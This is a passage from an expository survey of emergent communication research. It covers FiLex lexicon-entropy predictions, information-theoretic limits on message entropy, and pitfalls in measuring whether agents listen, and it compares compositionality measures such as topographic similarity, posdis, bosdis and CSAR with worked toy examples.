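Suppose there are four words, a to d, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. Each word starts with a weight of 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits. If the first draw is a, its weight rises to 1.25 and the total to 2, so a now has a probability of 62.5% and each other word has 12.5%. The entropy falls to 1.55 bits. If a comes up again, its probability rises to 75% and the entropy falls to 1.21 bits. If another word comes up, the entropy rises to 1.65 bits. The average entropy after two rounds is 1.37 bits.

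Changing one parameter at a time in this small example shows the direction of each of FiLex's predictions. The number of rounds, $N$, represents the number of updates to the agents' weights during training, and $\alpha$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

| FiLex parameter | Training setting | Change in the example | Average entropy, in bits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
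| $N$ | Training steps | 1 to 2 rounds | 1.55 to 1.37 | Falls |
| $S$ | Vocabulary size | 4 to 8 words | 1.55 to 2.22 | Rises |
| $\alpha$ | Learning rate | 1 to 10 | 1.55 to 0.47 | Falls |
| $\beta$ | Buffer size | 1 to 4 draws | 1.55 to 1.87 | Rises |
| $\beta$ | Temperature | 1 to 4 draws | 1.55 to 1.87 | Rises |

The parameter $\beta$ has two counterparts in training, the buffer size in proximal policy optimization and the temperature in the Gumbel-softmax method. Proximal policy optimization, which Boldt and Mortensen used, collects experience in a buffer while the agents' weights stay fixed, then updates the weights from the whole buffer. A larger buffer averages over more messages, just as a larger $\beta$ averages over more draws. In the Gumbel-softmax method, the sender's blend of symbols is almost a single symbol at a low temperature. A higher temperature makes the blend more even,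 so each update affects the symbols more smoothly.

In FiLex, words have no meanings, and every use of a word reinforces it, whether or not the receiver understood. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a related model that accounts for both meaning and the receiver's understanding. The sender has an urn for each state of the world, filled with balls that stand for messages, and the rewards from repeated play change the mix in each urn. That model can represent which message goes with which state, while FiLex describes only how often each word is used overall.

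### Twenty correct directions out of twenty

In *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022), they tested these predictions in four environments, with agents that send one symbol per message:

- In a game with no dynamics, every message earns a reward, as FiLex assumes.
- In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to recover a number between −1 and 1.
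- In a discrimination game, the objects come from 32 classes.
- In a navigation game, the sender guides the receiver to the center of a circle.

For each combination of environment and setting, they did 600 training runs with different values of the setting. They then calculated Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, between the setting and the entropy of the final vocabulary. It is +1 if entropy always rises with the setting and −1 if it always falls.

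| Training setting | FiLex | No dynamics | Reconstruction | Discrimination | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | −0.53 | −0.81 | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Vocabulary size | +0.67 | +0.12 | +0.93 | +0.15 | +0.36 |
| Learning rate | −0.87 | −0.74 | −0.35 | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| Buffer size | +0.93 | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Temperature | +0.93 | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.68 |

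The sign of the correlation matched FiLex's prediction in all 20 combinations. If each sign were a coin toss, the chance of that would be about one in a million. However, five of the correlations are weak, with a strength below 0.2. Counting those as misses leaves 15 matches out of 20, and 15 or more would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

These odds overstate the evidence because the 20 results are not independent. FiLex makes only one prediction for each setting, and the four environments share the same kind of agents and the same training method. If the environments tend to behave alike, the result is closer to five correct guesses, which has a 1 in 32 probability by chance. Coin tossing is also a weak baseline. Most people would guess without a model that a larger vocabulary leads to more varied use of words, and other researchers had already reported the effect of temperature.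 Boldt and Mortensen say the lack of an established model to compare against was one of their main difficulties.

The environment without dynamics was designed to match FiLex's assumptions, so its correlations should be closest to FiLex's. But the correlation between buffer size and entropy is only +0.07 there, compared with +0.93 in FiLex and +0.84 in the reconstruction game, which matches the assumptions less well. Something other than FiLex's mechanism may be producing the correlation in the reconstruction game.

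The range of values tested also matters. In the reconstruction game, entropy first falls with more training, as predicted, and then rises, so a different range could have reversed the sign of the correlation. Boldt and Mortensen suggest that agents in this game can more easily learn useful new words late in training. A similar problem affects buffer size in the navigation game. *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) tested a simpler version of FiLex on that game and found a correlation of +0.84, compared with +0.20 in the later paper. The earlier test used buffers of up to 32,768 steps in runs of only 50,000 steps, so the largest buffers allowed one or two rounds of updates. FiLex predicts high entropy after so few rounds for any $\beta$, so the test can't separate the effect of $\beta$ from that of $N$.

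Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that they developed the hypothesis and the experiments partly together, and that they had no principled way to choose the ranges for FiLex's own parameters. They added the temperature experiment after designing $\beta$ to represent buffer size, and they count it in the model's favor that the same parameter also covered temperature. A stricter test would be to change both settings at once. If buffer size and temperature both work through $\beta$, raising one and lowering the other should leave entropy about the same, which would not follow from separate guesses about each setting.

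Correctly predicting the direction of an effect has practical uses. For example, Boldt and Mortensen point out that if a researcher finds that larger rewards lead to lower entropy, the rewards might just be acting like a higher learning rate, in which case the finding is not new. But the model does not predict how large any effect will be. Its parameters have no fixed conversion into training settings, so a learning rate of 0.003 does not correspond to any particular $\alpha$.

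### How little a message can carry

FiLex also has no lower limit on entropy other than zero, because it has no task. In the navigation game, entropy never fell below 2 bits, the equivalent of four equally common words. The receiver needs at least three directions to reach any point on a plane, so some limit makes sense, but Boldt and Mortensen could not explain why the agents never settled on three words.

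Information theory supplies the missing limit. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which the sender sees a whole number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. The receiver sees the last $k$ digits and has to output all eight. If $k$ is 5, the receiver lacks only three digits, so eight symbols, or 3 bits, are enough. The sender could also use a different symbol for each of the 256 numbers, which would take 8 bits.

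They derive the limits from a chain of inequalities:

$$H(i_s) \ge H(m) \ge H(m \mid i_r) \ge H(o \mid i_r) \approx H(l \mid i_r)$$

The sender's message $m$ depends only on its input $i_s$, so the message can't have more entropy than that input. Knowing the receiver's input $i_r$ can't increase the entropy of the message. The receiver's output $o$ depends only on $m$ and $i_r$, so once $i_r$ is known, the output can't have more entropy than the message. After successful training, the output nearly always equals the correct answer $l$. In this game, the message's entropy therefore has to lie between $8-k$ and 8 bits.

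The inequalities allow any value in that range. Kharitonov and colleagues found that trained agents end up close to the lower limit with all three training methods they tried, even though two of the methods include a bonus for varied messages. During training, entropy fell toward the limit if it started above it and rose if it started below. Lower temperatures brought entropy closer to the limit. They found the same in a game of classifying pairs of handwritten digits, with the number of classes varied from 2 to 100.

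The one exception came when the receiver already saw all eight digits, where the messages still carried a good deal of information although none was needed. Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages and found that the receiver did just as well. It was ignoring them, so there was no pressure to simplify them.

They also derived new predictions from their explanation. If a nearly discrete channel makes it hard to pass large amounts of information, then agents trained on randomly assigned labels should struggle to memorize them together. An extra network layer should help much more in the sender, before the channel, than in the receiver, and its position should matter less at higher temperatures. The results matched these predictions. This is a more demanding test than repeating the original measurement, because the original results did not guarantee these outcomes.

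The same idea may explain why agents in the earlier experiment could communicate about blobs of noise. Naming one of 500 kinds of object takes about 9 bits, but comparing a shallow property of two pictures takes only a few.

Still, the entropy minimization that Kharitonov and colleagues describe is a regularity without a detailed process to explain it. The inequalities explain why entropy can't go lower, but not why it goes so low. FiLex describes how repeated use concentrates a vocabulary, but not where that should stop. A model that combined the two would predict that entropy falls to the minimum for the task and stays there. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) instead describes agents whose objective explicitly trades the information in a message against how surprising the message is to the receiver. With that objective, the pressure toward simplicity is an assumption, so entropy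 minimization could no longer count as a discovery about agents trained only to succeed.

Later evidence is mixed. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* reports a correlation of 0.57 between task success and entropy across 411 runs of a discrimination game with randomly chosen settings. More successful agents tended to use more varied language, as the lower limit would suggest, but Boldt and Mortensen also saw many languages that did not strictly minimize entropy. Selection may explain part of the difference, because Kharitonov and colleagues analyzed only runs with almost perfect success. Boldt and Mortensen could not build a theoretical model of the relationship and say the field needs one.

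### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers prove theorems about emergent codes. A theorem is certain given its assumptions, but we need experiments to check whether a particular pair of agents meets those assumptions.

Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, limit how much worse agents can do on new data than on their training data. Their bound simplifies to

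$$\text{gap} \le \left(\frac{2D}{\delta}\right)^{\frac{t-1}{t}} \sqrt{\frac{t}{t-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma$ limits how widely the agents' errors vary, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $D$ grows as training moves the agents' weights further from a starting guess, and $t$ is a number above 1 that the researcher can choose. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the data halves it if nothing else changes.

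The bound covers only new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. It does not apply to an agent that has never seen a red circle, which is the kind of generalization that most emergent-communication researchers care about. Xiao and colleagues built a prototype mobile network in which one agent monitors the traffic from apps and signals to another that allocates radio resources. Their method had a smaller gap than an earlier one. This supports the method but does not directly test the bound, because they did not calculate the bound for these agents or check whether the gap shrinks with more data at the predicted rate. The calculation matters because even a true bound is useless if it is larger than any error the agents could make.

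*From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) proves that if three or more agents train together and every pair does nearly as well as possible, there is a limit to how much their languages can differ. The proof assumes that agents coordinate well only when their languages are compatible. In the population study by Toquebiau and colleagues, agents with fixed roles succeeded without a shared language, which shows how much the theorem depends on this assumption.

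Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, came closest to the full cycle of model, prediction and test. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best possible codes for a channel of limited capacity differ only in which symbol stands for what, though the translation between two such codes may depend on the situation. This implies that agents from separate training runs should understand each other once someone translates the symbols.

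They tested this in a game where an aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal and sends one of four symbols to a ground vehicle. They trained 25 pairs of agents, each with a different seed. Agents from the same run succeeded 98% of the time, but a sender from one run and a receiver from another succeeded only 14.4% of the time. The best translation recovered about 17% of that difference, and even a control with shuffled symbols recovered about 9%. Letting the translation depend on the situation, as the theorem recommends, made the result slightly worse.

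Chauhan and Bera think the design of the game was the problem, though they admit they have not proved it. Episodes end as soon as the vehicle succeeds, so two of the four situations they distinguished almost never came up, and they had only about nine steps for one and two for the other from which to work out the translation. Their setup may also have failed to meet another condition. The theorem assumes a channel too narrow for the best possible performance, but four symbols are enough for four sectors, and a hand-written sender succeeded 99.9% of the time. The theorem also describes optimal codes, which training does not necessarily find. In another of their games, where two robot arms move a bar using four symbols, a hand-written sender succeeded 93.6% of the time and a trained one only 56.2%, hardly better than no communication.

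Chauhan and Bera also predicted that the symbols would reflect how the vehicle had to steer and not which sector held the goal. The symbols reflected both about equally, yet Chauhan and Bera still describe this as consistent with their theorem. A prediction is more useful if researchers write down beforehand which results would count against it.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses the gap between what is possible and what agents learn, for a class of games that includes signaling games. Earlier work in game theory and evolutionary biology showed that agents can settle on a code, but it usually didn't show how fast, and it didn't guarantee that they would reach the best code. The paper aims for a learning method with that guarantee. Such a method would help engineers more than scientists, because a guarantee about a specially designed method does not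 predict what ordinary training will produce.

### Whether a hypothesis needs a model

Boldt and Mortensen argue that a hypothesis without a theoretical model behind it does not help build a theory, because its success or failure has "anything to reflect back on" only if there is a model to support or revise. If someone finds that longer messages help agents generalize, and no model predicted it, the finding does not make any assumption more or less credible.

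The best objection is that someone has to find the facts before a model can account for them, and those facts can then be used to test the model. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them, and Newton's model gained much of its credibility because it implied Kepler's results. Emergent communication has a smaller example. Kharitonov and colleagues reported that temperature affects entropy before FiLex existed, and FiLex then had to reproduce that effect.

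Boldt and Mortensen's own definitions also weaken the claim. They say that every hypothesis comes from some model, even if only an implicit or intuitive one. Evtimova and colleagues expected longer messages to help because short ones would force the agents to specialize. A failed prediction would have cast doubt on that reasoning, even though they never wrote it down as a model. It seems more accurate to say that an explicit model makes a failure easier to interpret and harder to explain away.

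The strong version of the claim also sets a standard that the field can rarely meet. Boldt and Mortensen expect theories closer to those of economics than to those of physics. An economist can predict that a higher price will reduce sales, other things being equal, without being able to say by how much, and can name conditions under which the prediction should fail. FiLex already predicts the direction of effects, but it doesn't specify the conditions under which its predictions should fail. In the reconstruction game, entropy fell and then rose again with longer training, and Boldt and Mortensen offered a reason only after they had seen the curve. If useful new words are the reason, a revised model should predict in which other games entropy will rise again, and roughly when.

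## Choosing what to measure

Researchers can test a prediction about an emergent language only if they can measure the predicted property. Entropy is easy to measure because it has one agreed formula and requires only a count of symbols. Compositionality has many formulas, which can rank the same two languages in opposite orders. Researchers measuring either property also tend to assume that the receiver uses the messages, which is not always true.

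### Messages without a listener

In a signaling game, success above chance is good evidence of communication, because the receiver has no other way to find out what the sender saw. In richer environments, agents can also act and observe things for themselves, so they may do well while ignoring each other's messages. Most researchers in the 2010s showed that agents got higher rewards with a message channel than without one, then looked for patterns in the messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such patterns can be trusted as evidence of communication.

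The experiments used matrix games, in which two agents act at the same time and a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The agents' interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, one agent sent a single symbol and the other replied with one. Each agent had two, four or eight possible actions, and slightly more symbols than actions. Both agents could see both reward tables.

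When the tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the researchers drew new random tables for every round, each agent's next action became harder to guess, and the agents seemed to communicate. One sign was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Speaker consistency was 0.54 in the eight-action games, compared with 0.02 for random messages. A plot of one pair's behavior also showed an agent clearly announcing its next move.

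But the other agent was not using the announcements. Lowe and colleagues trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. In the eight-action games, speaker consistency was 0.60 and average reward was 1.13, against 1.12 with the real messages. They also measured the causal influence of communication by substituting each possible symbol in turn in a given game and calculating how much the other agent's choice of action changed. The influence was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

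The agents' messages matched their actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. To choose good actions, the network learned to sort situations by the best action, so anything computed from those layers was likely to reflect the action too. Speaker consistency, which measures this match, was 0.69 in the eight-action games even when the researchers never trained the part that produced messages. It fell to 0.02 when they gave each agent separate networks for acting and messaging. The messages were also redundant, since the reward tables alone predicted the other agent's action about as well.

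In Lowe and colleagues' terms, a sender shows positive signaling when its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and a receiver shows positive listening when those messages change what it does. Communication requires both, but most measures in use at the time tested only for signaling. The messages that the receiver ignored in Kharitonov and colleagues' number game are another case of signaling without listening.

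Measures of listening can also mislead. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action, pooled over many games. Suppose an agent always announces its action truthfully and its partner always makes the best response. With random reward tables, each of the partner's two actions is the best response to a given announcement in half of the games. Instantaneous coordination is then zero, although the partner listens perfectly. Causal influence avoids this error because it varies the message within a single game.

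If reward drops when the channel is switched off after training, the messages may still have contained nothing useful, because a neural network can fail on any unfamiliar input. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training separate agents without a channel and comparing them with the agents that had one. Their definition of positive listening is lenient, because a single message that changes behavior is enough to meet it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand" and defines stricter versions.

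Lowe and colleagues suspect that their agents' failure can happen wherever actions and messages share layers, a usual design in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that the failure is common. This particular failure cannot arise in an ordinary signaling game, because the sender's only action is its message.

### Similar meanings, similar messages

The most widely used measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, or topsim. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed it in 2006 for simulations of language evolution, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to neural agents. The idea is that changing one part of a compositional message should change only one part of its meaning, so similar objects should get similar messages. For every pair of objects $x_i$ and $x_j$ with messages $m_i$ and $m_j$, the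 researcher calculates a distance between the objects and a distance between the messages, then correlates the two lists:

$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d_{\text{meaning}}(x_i, x_j),\ d_{\text{message}}(m_i, m_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The usual message distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. In the toy world of two colors and two shapes, this equals the number of positions in which two messages differ. The compositional and holistic codes from the toy world then give these distances:

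| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Letters that differ, compositional code | Letters that differ, holistic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue square, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the compositional code the two lists are identical, so topsim is 1. For the holistic code, each list has an average of 4/3. The deviations from that average, multiplied pair by pair, add up to $2 \times \frac{1}{9} - 4 \times \frac{2}{9} = -\frac{2}{3}$. The squared deviations in each list add up to 4/3, so the correlation is $-\frac{2}{3} \div \frac{4}{3} = -0.5$. (Each list contains only two different values, so using ranks gives the same result.)

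All eight compositional codes score 1 and all 16 holistic codes score −0.5. In every holistic code, any two objects that have nothing in common get messages that differ in only one letter. A code picked at random from the 24 therefore has an expected score of exactly 0 in this world.

### Positions and symbols

A topsim score below 1 does not show what is wrong with a code, or whether anything is. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* therefore introduced two measures of more specific kinds of compositionality. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high if each position in a message gives information about only one attribute, as in "red triangle", where the first word gives the color and the second the shape:

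$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

$L$ is the message length and $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$. Position $j$ gives the most information about attribute $a_1^j$ and the second most about $a_2^j$. In the compositional code, the first letter gives one bit about color and none about shape, and the second does the reverse, so both terms are 1. In the holistic code, the second letter gives one bit about shape, but the first gives nothing about either attribute on its own. The first letter's term is therefore 0 and the second's is 1, so posdis is 0.5.

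Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, does not depend on the order of symbols. It uses the same formula with $n_j$, the number of times symbol $j$ occurs in the message, in place of $s_j$, and averages over the alphabet. It is high if each symbol relates to one attribute wherever it appears, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

The next table applies all three measures to four codes for the toy world, including the earlier code that conveys only color. The variable-order code uses B for blue, R for red, S for square and C for circle, and puts B before the shape letter but R after it. In French, some adjectives similarly come before the noun and others after it.

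| Code | Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | Objects rebuilt correctly | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | aa, ba, ab, bb | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holistic | ba, aa, ab, bb | 100% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Color only | aa, bb, aa, bb | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variable order | BS, SR, BC, CR | 100% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

No measure in the table is accurate for all four codes. The compositional code gets the lowest bosdis because the letter a means blue in the first position and square in the second. Anyone who knows the four letters of the variable-order code can understand every message, but its topsim is only 0.5. The color-only code also has a topsim of 0.5 and perfect scores on the other two measures, even though it leaves out shape. Researchers therefore have to check that the agents succeed before interpreting these scores, and *Compositionality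 and Generalization in Emergent Languages* analyzes only runs with more than 99.9% success in training.

The measures also give conflicting results for larger languages. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues wrote three miniature languages by hand, each with 16 objects and three-symbol messages. One had a perfect posdis but a topsim of 0.82, because it used two positions for one attribute. The other two both had a topsim of 0.75, but one had a bosdis of 0.13 and the other 1. Across all the successful languages that emerged from training, the correlation between topsim and posdis was only 0.08, compared with 0.38 between topsim and bosdis and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis.

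They also found that topsim and bosdis fell when agents had larger alphabets or longer messages. They consider this a flaw in the measures, since a good measure should not depend much on the channel. But the languages themselves may also have become less compositional as the channel grew, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The same ambiguity affects the many studies that change the alphabet and report the effect on compositionality.

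### Synonyms, negation and fused meanings

Some features of human languages lower these scores without making the languages less compositional. Synonyms are the simplest case. Suppose the toy sender has two letters for blue and uses each half the time, but has one letter for red and a fixed order. A listener would understand every message, but posdis falls from 1 to 0.83. Topsim also falls, because two messages with the same meaning can now differ by a letter. Bailey and colleagues illustrate the problem with "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same thing but share few words. Negation creates the opposite mismatch, since adding "not" changes few words but a great deal of meaning.

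Researchers have responded with new measures. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measures synonymy separately, as $H(\text{symbol} \mid \text{attribute value}) / \log(\text{alphabet size})$. This is 0 if a given value always gets the same symbol and 1 if every symbol is equally likely. The paper includes similar measures for ambiguity and free word order, so researchers can tell whether a low topsim comes from ordinary variation or from a lack of structure. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of languages that people and language models develop in a communication game, reports these measures alongside topsim for that reason. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) covers fusion, in which one unit expresses several attributes at once. The "-s" in "she walks", for example, marks person, number and tense. The paper's modified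 topsim treats each pair of attributes as one fused attribute and takes the highest score.

*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested existing measures of compositionality on constructed languages with known structure. A language is trivially compositional, in the paper's terms, if the meaning of a phrase is just the overlap of the meanings of its parts, as with "blue circle". In "not blue", one word changes what the other contributes. Most of the measures gave poor scores to this more complex kind of compositionality.

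In tests by Korbak and colleagues, tree reconstruction error, which Jacob Andreas proposed in 2019, was the only single measure that classified every language correctly. It fits an explicitly compositional system to the messages and measures how far the actual messages are from the ones that system produces. The researcher has to supply the parts of each meaning and the order in which they combine. For a red ball on a brown table, the researcher must specify that "red" goes with "ball" and "brown" with "table". Nobody can supply this for photographs whose relevant features are unknown. Combining topsim, posdis and bosdis also gave correct answers, although each made mistakes on its own.

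### Extracting the units of a message

Posdis and bosdis treat each symbol as a unit of meaning, which is like analyzing English one letter at a time. Boldt and Mortensen developed a method called CSAR to find the actual units, described in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*. Its input is a list of messages, each with the set of attribute values it describes. The name stands for its four steps:

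1. **Count.** The program considers every sequence of adjacent symbols as a possible form and every set of attribute values as a possible meaning. It counts how often they occur together and calculates the mutual information for each pair.
2. **Select.** It adds the pair with the highest mutual information to its list of units.
3. **Ablate.** It deletes that form and meaning wherever they occur together.
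4. **Repeat.** It recalculates the scores on what remains, until no forms or meanings are left or it reaches a set limit.

In the variable-order code, the letter B occurs exactly when the object is blue, so their mutual information is 1 bit. The message BS occurs exactly when the object is a blue square, but the mutual information is only 0.81 bits because the message is rarer. If the program selects B first, deleting it leaves S, SR, C and CR. Later rounds add R, S and C with their meanings. The compositional code with only two letters is harder for the program because the letter a means blue in one place and square in another, and the program ignores position. Boldt and Mortensen suggest forms that include position as a possible extension.

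Nobody has a list of the true units of any emergent language, so Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial languages whose units they knew, with complications such as synonyms, ambiguous forms, meaningless symbols and shuffled word order. They scored CSAR and two older word-alignment methods from machine translation by how many of each method's units were real and how many of the real units it found. CSAR did much better than the older methods at finding forms with their meanings. It did worst with small datasets, overlapping forms and languages that were not compositional.

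They then applied CSAR to human language, where readers can judge the results. From English words it extracted "re-" and the past-tense ending "-ed". From image captions it identified "bike" and "bicycle" as synonyms, and from English sentences with German translations it matched "Member States" to "Mitgliedstaaten". Some matches were weaker, such as "sink" with toothbrush.

Given these checks, CSAR likely finds units when a language has them. The checks are weaker evidence for languages that work differently from both the artificial ones and English, as some emergent languages may. CSAR also never reconsiders a selection, so an early mistake affects later selections.

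Boldt and Mortensen applied it to five emergent languages. In two, the sender saw lists of attributes, and in the other three it saw images of shapes.

| Sender's task | Symbols per unit | Attribute values per unit | Synonymy, in bits | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe four attributes with four values each | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.35 |
| Describe eight yes-or-no attributes | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.39 |
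| Indicate one image | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| Indicate a set of images with something in common | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| Indicate a concept, with different images for the receiver | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.17 |

Units were often longer than one symbol, which casts doubt on measures that assume one symbol per unit. In the third language, almost every unit carries a single attribute value, which suggests compositionality, but topsim is close to 0. This language also has the highest synonymy of the five, which may explain part of the difference. The language with the fewest values per unit has the lowest topsim and the one with the most has the highest, the opposite of what would happen if the two measures agreed. Boldt and Mortensen see no obvious relationship and consider five languages too few to settle the question.

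Rule detection can show which information the messages leave out. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that groups messages by one attribute value, such as all those about circles, and looks for positions that hold the same symbol throughout the group. It discards positions that never change in any message. In one language about pairs of shapes, seven of the ten positions never changed, and no position indicated how the shapes were arranged. A topsim score would not have revealed this. On photographs, agents reached about 95% accuracy with a topsim of almost 0. The program still found 12 to 25 rules per sender, but some rules were long symbol combinations for a single attribute value, so more rules did not indicate a more compositional language.

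Translation can be used to measure a language without listing any attributes. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained a translation system on agents' messages about photographs and a separate collection of English captions, without matching messages to captions. They compared its translations with human captions of the same photographs. Translations of messages from the four types of game they tested scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, compared with 0.07 for messages from agents that communicated at random. The translations usually captured the main objects but not the details.

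Levy and colleagues also found that agents with lower task success can produce messages that translate better. Agents that had to distinguish photographs from the same category chose correctly among ten candidates 70.5% of the time, against 80.2% for agents with randomly chosen distractors, but their messages had a slightly higher BLEU score, 7.4 against 6.9. Because the translator has learned what captions typically contain, a fluent translation alone is weak evidence that the message contained all the same information.

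### Two standard measures or several

New studies still use different measures. *CtD* (2026) uses five measures of compositionality, including posdis and bosdis. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) defines its own measure, which finds the symbol that best predicts each part of the meaning and averages the remaining uncertainty. Results from such papers are hard to compare, even if both report that a language became more compositional.

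Bailey and colleagues want the field to converge on topsim and generalization, each of which already appears in 26 of the studies they tabulated. Their strongest argument is that researchers have managed to use only these two measures when they don't know which attributes matter, as with photographs. Generalization requires only objects that the agents have not seen, and topsim requires only a way to calculate the distance between objects. The two also complement each other, because topsim describes the sender's messages, while generalization depends on both agents.

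They propose to fix topsim's weaknesses with a family of versions that use different distances. A version that allows for free word order, for example, could use Jaccard similarity, the share of symbols that two messages have in common regardless of position. In the toy world, this raises the variable-order code's topsim from 0.5 to 1. But it also gives a score of 0 to all 24 of the original one-to-one codes, including the eight compositional ones, because ab and ba now count as the same message. Each version would thus measure a different kind of compositionality, and researchers would still have to choose between them.

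Photographs add another difficulty because the researcher needs a way to measure the distance between images. Two groups used an image-recognition network for this, and in their experiments topsim correlated poorly with generalization. Bailey and colleagues prefer to use the agents' own internal representations. This makes sense if agents notice features that people don't, but similarity in meaning would then be measured differently for each language. Two pairs of agents could get the same score while organizing the photographs in completely different ways. Scores would therefore be harder to compare, though the standard was meant to make them comparable.

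Several measures are useful because compositionality is several properties. Fixed word order, reusable symbols and understandable new combinations can occur separately, and a single average would hide which of them changed. Lowe and colleagues likewise conclude that "no single metric or test will tell the whole story" about whether agents communicate. But a researcher who computes ten measures and then chooses among them can usually find one that moved in the desired direction.

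These positions are compatible if the measures serve different purposes. Every paper could report generalization and topsim with one fixed distance, so that readers can compare studies. A researcher with a hypothesis about word order or synonyms would add the measure that fits it and say in advance what result they expect. When objects are attribute lists, much of the standardization would leave results unchanged. Twelve of the 26 topsim studies compare objects by cosine similarity and ten by counting matching or differing attributes. If every object has one value for each attribute, these methods rank the pairs of objects identically and give the same topsim.

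### When a higher score is better

A standard measure would not be enough to determine which languages are good. A metric measures a property, while an evaluation metric also defines whether higher or lower values are better for a stated purpose. Topsim is only a metric, so if restarting agents raises it from 0.3 to 0.6, the language has changed, but whether it has improved depends on what the language is for.

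A scientist who is testing a prediction about restarts needs to measure topsim accurately but doesn't need the score to be high. Synonyms, ambiguity and flexible word order lower topsim in human languages as well as emergent ones, so a scientist who wants a humanlike language would aim for the score of human languages rather than a perfect 1.

An engineer could use topsim as an evaluation metric if higher scores reliably led to something useful, such as success at the game or better generalization. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) found a negative correlation or none between compositionality scores and success, apart from one result that it attributes to noise, but it had only five runs for each type of game. The evidence on generalization is mixed. Even if the link were reliable, topsim would only be a substitute for the real goal, and the engineer could usually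 measure success on new objects directly.

Substitute measures also become less informative once researchers optimize for them. Bailey and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Vithanage and colleagues added a version of topsim to the agents' training objective. A high score then shows mainly that the training worked, not that the pressures of communication produce compositional languages, and it does not guarantee the benefits that made compositionality attractive.

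Boldt and Mortensen put the problem definition before the evaluation metric. If people need to monitor what agents tell each other, for example, a translation score is a reasonable metric, because messages people can read are easier to monitor. XferBench also starts from a purpose, so a better score on it counts as an improvement.

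## Two hypotheses put to the test

Researchers have often expected compositional codes to emerge only when the agents' networks are neither too small nor too large, and to help agents communicate about new objects. Experiments with explicit measures and repeated runs supported each hypothesis only in part.

### A range of network sizes

*Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trade-off in which a compositional code saves memory but needs longer messages. For example, five colors and five shapes make 25 objects. If messages are written in zeros and ones, agents that give every object an arbitrary code need only 5 bits per message, because $2^5 = 32$, but they have to remember 25 separate codes. Agents with a compositional code have to remember only ten, one for each color and each shape, but they need 6 bits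 per message, 3 for the color and 3 for the shape.

They turned this into limits on network size by describing the objects with a grammar. In the 25-object world, one rule makes every description a color followed by a shape, and ten more rules list the colors and shapes. That gives 11 rules, 2 categories and 10 symbols, or 23 items. If each item takes $k$ weights to store, a network needs $23k$ weights to learn the grammar. A network that memorizes has to store a whole message for each training object. With 20 training objects and 6-bit messages, that comes to 120 bits, or $120k$ weights. Between the two limits the network has room for the rules but not for the list, so it should learn the rules:

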